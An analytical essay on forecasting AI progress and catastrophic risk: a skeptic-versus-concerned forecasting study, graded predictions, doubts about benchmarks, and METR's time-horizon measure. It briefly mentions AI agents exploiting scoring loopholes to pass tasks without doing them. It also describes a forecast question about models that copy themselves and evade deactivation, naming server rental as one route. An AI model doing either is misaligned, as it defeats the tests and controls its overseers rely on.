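Suppose a skeptic puts catastrophe at 0.1%, gives some crux event a 1% chance, and would move to 2% if it happened. A concerned forecaster is at 20%, gives the event a 50% chance, and would move to 30%. Their beliefs if it does not happen are:

- Skeptic: (0.1% − 1% × 2%) / 99% = 0.08% / 0.99, or about 0.081%
- Concerned forecaster: (20% − 50% × 30%) / 50% = 5% / 0.5 = 10%

| | Skeptic | Concerned | Gap in percentage points | D |
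|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.1% | 20% | 19.9 | 0.477 |
| The event happens | 2% | 30% | 28.0 | 0.370 |
| It does not happen | 0.081% | 10% | 9.9 | 0.212 |

If the event happens, both forecasters become more worried and the gap in percentage points widens. D still falls, because the skeptic's odds rise about twentyfold while the concerned forecaster's less than double. If the event does not happen, the skeptic's estimate hardly changes and the concerned forecaster's halves.

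Their odds on the event are 1:99 and 1:1. The geometric mean is about 1:10, so *w* is about 9%. Their expected disagreement after learning the answer is 0.227, which makes the VOD about 0.25. Learning the answer should therefore remove a little over half of their disagreement.

The concerned forecaster's value of information (VOI) is about 0.014, roughly 75 times the skeptic's, which is about 0.00019. As percentages of each forecaster's maximum VOI, the two are much closer, at 6.5% and 5.4%.

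Each forecaster also expects the answer to move the other's estimate closer to their own. The skeptic thinks the event almost certainly won't happen, and expects the concerned forecaster's estimate to fall to 10.2% on average. The concerned forecaster expects the skeptic's estimate to rise to about 1% on average. Neither expects their own estimate to change on average.

### What would have changed their minds

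The study's best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. It was the most unifying question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The median skeptic gave such a finding a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. If it happened, the median skeptic would have raised their estimate of AI existential risk from 0.1% to 1%.

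Even so, for the median pair the answer would remove only about 5% of the disagreement, or roughly one percentage point out of 22.7. The invented crux would remove about ten times as much because its concerned forecaster would drop from 20% to 10% if nothing happened, while the concerned median in the study would drop only from 25% to 22.8%. The wording of the study's question also leaves room for dispute, since a model might evade deactivation by renting servers from several companies or by the much harder method of breaking into a guarded data centre.

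For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median skeptic would learn nothing from the concerned group's question, which was also the most likely of all the questions to push the groups apart. Among other topics, the concerned group cared most about war between major powers, dangerous AI abilities and progress on alignment, while the skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and about AI that seeks power or interferes in elections.

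Some popular topics had no value of information (VOI) for the median member of either group, including faster US growth before 2030 and AI systems that write successful apps and academic articles unaided. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a public collection of the study's data and code, includes the case of a skeptic called Eve (an alias). Eve gave a 15% chance to a question about AI-enabled cyberattacks but put the chance of catastrophe at 3% whatever the answer, so the question's VOI for Eve was zero.

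One of the questions asked whether AI would supply the key pieces of a solution to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The answer now appears to be yes, because Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem, with Claude's help. In 2023 the median skeptic gave this a 20% chance, compared with 10% for the concerned group, and expected it to make no difference to the risk of catastrophe. These skeptics could therefore consistently accept the proof without changing their estimate of that risk, even if it changed their view of what AI can do.

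The question about 15% world growth by 2070 shows even more clearly that views on AI's capability are separate from views on catastrophe. Such growth would largely settle whether AI is transformative, but participants would still disagree about whether it is safe. The concerned group gave it a median probability of 43% and the skeptics 2%, and no other question was as informative for the concerned group. If the growth occurred, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would become neither. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would mean dangerous AI was on its way.

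Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that expectations for the years to 2030 explain little of the disagreement. This holds for each of their questions considered separately, but they did not ask what people would believe if several of the events happened together. Seven years of news could therefore narrow the disagreement more than the score for any one question suggests.

The conditional forecasts were also unstable. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant gave a 37% chance of catastrophe if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030. When the organisers asked again and recommended spending about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, which meant that the disasters now lowered the forecast instead of raising it. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would not change their estimates much, yet some lowered their estimates during the project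 because governments had begun to take notice.

### Where the groups were closer

The groups differed less over longer periods and a wider range of harms. The organisers asked about a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and very low human well-being, where AI or its misuse was the cause. The median forecasts were:

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
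|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group saw about a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the skeptics about 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues stress the difference in timing, but the wider definition of a bad outcome also accounts for much of the narrower gap. Before 2100 alone, the concerned group's figure for a bad outcome is less than five times the skeptics', whereas its figure for existential catastrophe was more than 160 times theirs even at the end of the project. The groups also had different harms in mind. The median skeptic gave a 4% chance that people would use AI to make life miserable by 2100, for instance through a surveillance state, and about a 0.02% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction. The concerned group's medians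 were 2% and 12%.

The two sides nearly agreed about AI's capability in the long run. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But when the organisers asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven skeptics answering "never".

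Skeptics explained the gap of several centuries by arguing that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that physical skill would lag behind cognitive skill, and that society might not deploy powerful AI widely. The median skeptic gave that last possibility a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group. These doubts concern speed and diffusion, much like those of Williams's responsible skeptics.

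### Different starting points

That leaves differences in worldview. The groups disagreed about which claims are extraordinary enough to need extraordinary evidence. The skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within decades, while the concerned group thought it was that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves.

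A concerned participant under the alias Teshi described how this affects the arithmetic. Skeptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. With five such things, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, the first method puts the chance of extinction at about 3% and the second at about 97%. Both calculations are valid. The groups disagree about whether extinction takes five failures or only one, and neither could settle that by pointing to a past case.

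Rosenberg and colleagues inferred worldviews from what participants wrote rather than measuring them, so much of the support for this explanation comes from the weakness of the others. They also make the simpler point that people with different priors had spent two months exchanging arguments and had received very little new evidence about AI.

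## Whose forecasts of AI progress have been right?

The skeptics in the eight-week study came from a much larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for high-school students.

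| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal performance by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the four probabilities in each column gives about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters. That makes the results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts, but this ratio greatly overstates the experts' advantage, because multiplying treats the four results as independent when the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. On the Olympiad question alone, the ratio is under 4.

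Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy, and only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group of participants from the worst. Climate technology probably helps to explain this, because both groups expected too much progress there. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Superforecasters tended to expect slower change than experts did in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on hydrogen.

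Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. This gives some support to optimists who extrapolate from current trends, though a trend that holds for three years may change within ten.

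The institute had hoped that the accuracy of participants' short-run forecasts would show whose long-run views to trust. But the correlations between that accuracy and participants' estimates of the risks by 2100 were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### One year ahead

People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that asked 421 people, between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI later helped score the answers. Most respondents found the survey through X or a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

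Their median forecast was almost exact on two of the five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, they expected 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research and sets human experts' level at 1, they expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). They underestimated the scores on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems, where they missed by the most (62% forecast, 82% actual). Many respondents had thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, so distrust of the companies seems to have made the Cybench forecast worse.

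The FrontierMath result is partly due to timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% when the previous best was 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that by the end of 2024, o3 had already beaten the score that the median respondent before the announcement expected for the end of 2025. The survey's near-perfect median therefore depended on people who answered after seeing o3. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, guessed too high. The 15 who answered *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median of about 66%.

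The survey's respondents were less accurate about events other than benchmark results. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even if revenue had tripled from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, which was at the high end of the growth respondents expected, it would have reached only $19.2 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", and it did. They overestimated the public's reaction, with the median respondent predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

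### The experts' panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' claims of imminent superintelligence.

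Many of the survey's near-term forecasts have already proved too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out in a comment on that post that the test set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four leading models had previously solved one each, and three different problems between them. A forecast of 14% meant about two problems, so it was clearly too low, but solving three more than expected is weak evidence of a large jump in ability.

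*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, recalls predicting 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, more than most panelists expected. AI scored 94% by September 2026. The panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July. Todd's own revenue forecast, $225 billion, may prove too high.

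The panel has revised its views but has kept underestimating progress. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it forecast the longest time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* records that on May 8 METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had unveiled on April 7. The panelists' forecast for December was therefore roughly the ability of a system that already existed but that METR had not yet measured.

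By then the superforecasters no longer looked like the more skeptical group. They expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon in 2028, while the experts expected it in 2030. Nine months after first rating AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, 264 panelists rated it again. The superforecasters' average had risen by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20. In a survey published in February 2026, superforecasters' median answer was that AI would beat them at forecasting by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The Forecasting Research Institute found in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably matched them by July.

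### The largest miss

The worst forecast in this record came from people who build AI. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. AI solved such a problem in 2026, about 28 years earlier.

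Other groups' forecasts were closer, but few expected it so soon. The median expert on LEAP gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. Those who gave low figures often argued from the base rate, as mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize was announced. But that rate was for human mathematicians, so it was a poor guide to how soon AI would solve one. Todd, whose forecasts were usually bolder than the panel's, had given only a 7% chance by December 2027.

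The wording of a question affects how bad such misses look. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast among 17 forecasters was December 2035, but that question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof after peer review. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which took months of expert guidance, would not satisfy it. Still, no reasonable reading of the researchers' question would eliminate a gap of 28 years.

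A few people instead expected progress too early. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. A scorecard of hits and misses would count this as a miss, without showing that McLau was wrong by only about a year. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was among the few who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

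### How the optimists did

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, is the optimists' most detailed forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo have been grading it by comparing the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. If something takes twelve months instead of the nine in the scenario, the pace is 75%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) put the overall pace at about 65%, which they later revised to 75%. By August the AI Futures Project was estimating 70–90%.

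So the scenario overestimated the pace of progress, but by much less than most other forecasts underestimated it. It predicted that scores on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. According to the August review, China had also not merged its AI projects, and the leading American companies had not reached the level of security the scenario describes. The scenario's biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI, which respondents to the 2025 survey also misjudged.

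People grading their own work have an interest in the result and some freedom in how to calculate it. Averaging over individual predictions would have given Lifland and Kokotajlo 75% in February, but they chose the method that gave the lower figure. The rise since then does not by itself show that events have caught up with the scenario, because the August review dropped some old predictions and included new ones. *AI 2027* also described the course of events its authors thought most likely, and their median dates were later. Lifland's median for AI that outperforms the best human coders was 2030, so a pace somewhat below 100% was no surprise to him.

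In 2021, when large language models still interested mainly specialists, Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast of AI progress up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that it could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge.

Several famous individual predictions failed outright. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows eleven of them, and by September 2026 it had settled five, with one success and four failures:

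- **Geoffrey Hinton**, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016: "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The number of radiologists in the United States instead grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, and there is a shortage.
- **Elon Musk** wrote in 2024: "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." *2025 in AI predictions* grades this "mostly false", since AI was already better than people at some things and much worse at others.
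- **Dario Amodei**, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.
- **Sam Altman**, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year.

Hinton's claim was about how well a machine would read scans, while the Ledger tests whether radiologists lost their jobs. Radiologists could keep their jobs even if a machine read scans better than they do, so the growth in their numbers refutes his advice more clearly than his claim about performance. Altman said only that something might happen, so his forecast can hardly be wrong. Musk said "probably", which implies a chance above 50%, but his milestone is too vague to grade precisely.

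The one success came in a bet between two optimists about AI progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, bet Christiano that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and he won.

Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen within six months, we should expect it within six to eighteen. This correction fits Amodei's forecasts better than Hinton's five-year forecast, which has already taken ten years. It can't yet be applied to Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI", because the deadline is still a little way off.

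| Forecaster and date | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | Yes, July 2025 | Too low |
| Domain experts, 2022 | The same | 8.6% | Yes, July 2025 | Too low |
| 2025 survey, winter 2024–25 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Very small |
| 2025 survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
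| 2025 survey | Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn | Too low |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| LEAP superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | $90bn | $100bn by July | Too low |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem | About 2054 | 2026 | 28 years late |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Overall pace | 100% | 70–90% | Too fast |
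| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company's revenue, September 2026 | $38bn | About $65bn | Too low |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI better than radiologists, no need to train more | By 2021 | More radiologists, and a shortage | Too early |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | 2025 | Mostly false | Too early |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | 2025 | Missed | Too early |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed | Too early |

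### Who chose the questions, and who answered them

The results in a table like this depend heavily on which forecasts it includes. The Ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, which are seldom modest, so its score of one in five doesn't show how often optimists are right. Surveys tend to have the opposite bias. They need questions with clear answers, which favours benchmarks, and asking about a benchmark that AI has already mastered is pointless. Forecasters therefore get many questions about tests where scores can still rise.

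Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, makes this point about her own forecasts. In January 2026 she listed ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of the others. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reviews them as of August 13. AI had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game. Nobody had documented it organising a child's birthday party, and it was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, Cotra thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected, with mathematics well ahead and logistics about on schedule. But she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, and her forecasts would have looked less cautious if the list had included more logistical tasks like the wedding.

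Errors in a test can also distort a score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Forecasters in 2025 were predicting results on the old version, but the 94% that Todd cites came after the revision.

The choice of forecasters also matters. Conference researchers might be unusually hopeful about their own field, a concern that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises about expert surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, took steps to limit and measure such bias in the previous survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in 2023. On mathematics, the researchers of 2024 were much too pessimistic, so an excess of enthusiasts cannot explain that error. Wording may be a bigger problem, because researchers give very different dates for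 the full automation of jobs and for machines that can do every task, although the two sound nearly the same.

LEAP is a careful survey, but its forecast for AGI is easy to misread. The panel's median expert expects AGI "by 2050" if it arrives this century, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Together, the two figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The experts were also forecasting whether most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, so each was partly predicting the others' opinions. The institute has already revised *Introducing LEAP*, its first account of the results, after readers noticed that it had misdescribed another question of this type.

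Choosing forecasters after the event also makes it easy to mistake luck for skill. If 421 people each have a 5% chance of getting a hard question right by luck, about 21 of them will, and one will probably get two such questions right. Kokotajlo's record is more impressive than that because he published detailed forecasts in advance and people have followed them since. But it is still one person's record, and many of his successes have the same cause, the steady improvement of language models.

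### What a good record can support

Suppose an optimist's forecasts for the past two years were all correct. Whether a skeptic should then expect superintelligence soon depends on what the skeptic predicted for those years.

Suppose a FrontierMath score of at least 40% has a 60% chance if superintelligence is near. One skeptic thinks progress on benchmarks will soon stall if superintelligence is not near, and gives the score a 10% chance in that case. The likelihood ratio is 6, so reaching the score should raise a prior of 1% to about 5.7%. A second skeptic expects benchmark scores to climb quickly either way, and gives the score a 55% chance if superintelligence is not near. The ratio is then about 1.1, so reaching the score should hardly change the prior.

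Erdil has been a skeptic of the second kind. Epoch AI cites Erdil and Lifland as two people whose timelines differ mainly because they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal. The survey data fit this explanation. Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts, but they were no more accurate than those who expected it later. They did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

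The optimists' failures are no more decisive. Amodei's missed deadline counts against his judgment of timing. It would count against the idea that AI will eventually automate programming only if people who expect that never to happen had predicted events better. They did not, since benchmark scores and revenue both rose faster than most forecasters expected. Forecasts about the wider economy don't show which camp predicts better either, because Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

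Forecasters who were too low in 2022, 2025 and 2026 have reason to predict faster progress next time, because unbiased forecasts would not keep missing in the same direction. A model that already existed nearly matched the LEAP experts' forecast for the end of the year, which shows that they had not fully adjusted for their earlier misses. But raising a forecast of next year's scores is a smaller step than raising the probability of an intelligence explosion. Cotra thinks an explosion could come as soon as this year, but she does not automatically raise her probability of one when easier milestones come early.

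The tournament's next answers are due in 2030. One question is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the superforecasters put the chance of that at 1% and the domain experts put it at 9%.

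## Why do skeptics distrust benchmark scores?

Many of the forecasts checked so far were about benchmarks. A rising score is evidence of wider ability only if the benchmark measures what people think it measures. Skeptics have several reasons to doubt that it does, and better testing removes some of those doubts.

### Leaked questions

Developers train language models on much of the public internet, which includes published test questions and often their answers. Because of this overlap, which researchers call contamination, a model may repeat a remembered answer instead of solving the problem.

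Researchers can test whether memorised answers inflate a benchmark score by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing the results. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and models that were better at reproducing the old ones tended to fall further. The leading models of the time lost almost nothing, so memorised answers could not explain their high scores.

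Even new benchmark questions can lose their value once they are published. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a 2023 blog post, warned that solutions to any published set of tasks may leak into later training data. Private tests stay out of training data longer. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs its private tasks only with providers that keep no data from the runs. Unsolved problems are safer still, because they have no answers to leak.

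### Training for the test

A developer can also raise a score without training on the actual questions, by training on similar tasks or adjusting the model until the score goes up. The score then improves more than the ability it is meant to measure. Skeptics worry about this most when the developer has seen the test.

The best-known case is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI released in November 2024. Epoch first disclosed that OpenAI had funded it on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, and admitted it should have pushed harder for openness.

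The public version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. Epoch had also arranged to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems. This allows a more direct check, since a model that had learned the other solutions should do noticeably worse on those 50. But the affair showed that a developer can have privileged access to a test even when an outside organisation writes it.

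### Choosing what to publish

Test scores contain random error, so a company that tests many versions of a model and publishes the best result will usually overstate its ability. If 27 versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about two standard deviations too high on average.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous models' answers, before it released Llama 4. Meta then advertised second place for an experimental version tuned for conversation, but the version it released to the public later ranked around 30th.

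Outside testers can prevent this if they publish whatever they find. METR says it publishes every estimate it can stand behind once a model is public, though it lacks the staff to test every model. Its tests before release are less independent. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement, had ten business days of access for capability testing, and let Anthropic review and edit its summary, though METR approved the final text. Naam objects that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its November report on AI research at the company. An independent tester still depends on the developer for access and permission to publish.

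### Mistakes in the test

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

The objection that answer keys contain errors often helps the optimists. A model that gives the right answer loses a mark if the key is wrong, so a very able model will score below 100%. But errors also make small differences near the top of the scale hard to interpret, and a model that agrees with a wrong key may have memorised it.

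Scoring loopholes inflate benchmark scores, because they let an AI pass without doing the task. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for runs where this happened, and rescores them where necessary.

### Passing the exam without being able to do the job

Even a fresh, private and error-free test may be a poor guide to the work it stands for. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, with a score in about the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez re-examined that figure in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024). It came from a comparison with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it in July. Martínez's estimates for other comparison groups were much lower:

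| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| July test takers | Below 69th percentile | About 48th |
| First-time test takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4's reported score was still high enough to pass. But the model did worst on the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's work than multiple-choice questions are. Even a correct percentile would have been weak evidence of whether it could practise law. *Toward Better AI Milestones* argued that GPT-4 passed by memorising a huge amount of material, while lacking the memory and reliable reasoning that a lawyer needs.

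Programming tests have a similar weakness. SWE-bench Verified counts a bug fix as correct if the software passes its automated tests. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing fixes that recent AI agents wrote. METR adds that more human feedback or better prompting might make the agents more useful than this suggests.

*Toward Better AI Milestones* proposed measuring AI by real work instead, such as whether it could complete a software project that takes a skilled programmer an hour, a day or a month. METR later built a similar measure.

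### How METR measures time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The method has four steps:

1. **Time skilled people.** METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, typically about four times in all. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours.
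2. **Run the AI.** The AI attempts each task six times with suitable software tools, and a program scores the results.
3. **Fit a curve.** METR estimates how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. **Read off the horizons.** The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve has this form, where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person:

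log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = α − β × log₂(*t*)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable AI, and β is the amount by which the log odds fall each time the task length doubles. Suppose that for some AI, with *t* in minutes, α is 4.14 and β is 0.6. The curve then gives these chances:

| Task length for a person | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
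| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The 50% horizon is two hours. An 80% chance of success corresponds to log odds of 1.39. Log odds fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 halvings (1.39 / 0.6) below two hours, or about 24 minutes. If a better AI has log odds 0.6 higher on every task, both horizons double.

An AI with a two-hour horizon usually works for much less than two hours, because it finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

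Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. An AI's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas a curve based only on task length predicts about 60%. Something other than length therefore strongly affects which tasks an AI can do.

### The estimates and their trend

GPT-4's 50% time horizon was about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, in early 2025, was about 50 minutes. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could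 finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After it revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate was about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those released in 2025 alone. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) so quickly. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when Faisal gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

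The 80% horizon may have followed a different trend from the 50% horizon. Commenters on the forum post noticed that Opus 4.6 stood out much less at 80% than at 50%, and suspected that noise had inflated the 50% figure. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to leave an AI unsupervised, because an AI that fails half the time needs a lot of checking.

### Few long tasks

METR has far fewer long tasks than short ones, and it more often guesses how long the long ones take humans. When an AI completes most of the tasks, the few it fails have a large effect on the estimate. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to about 13 months of AI progress at the current pace. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

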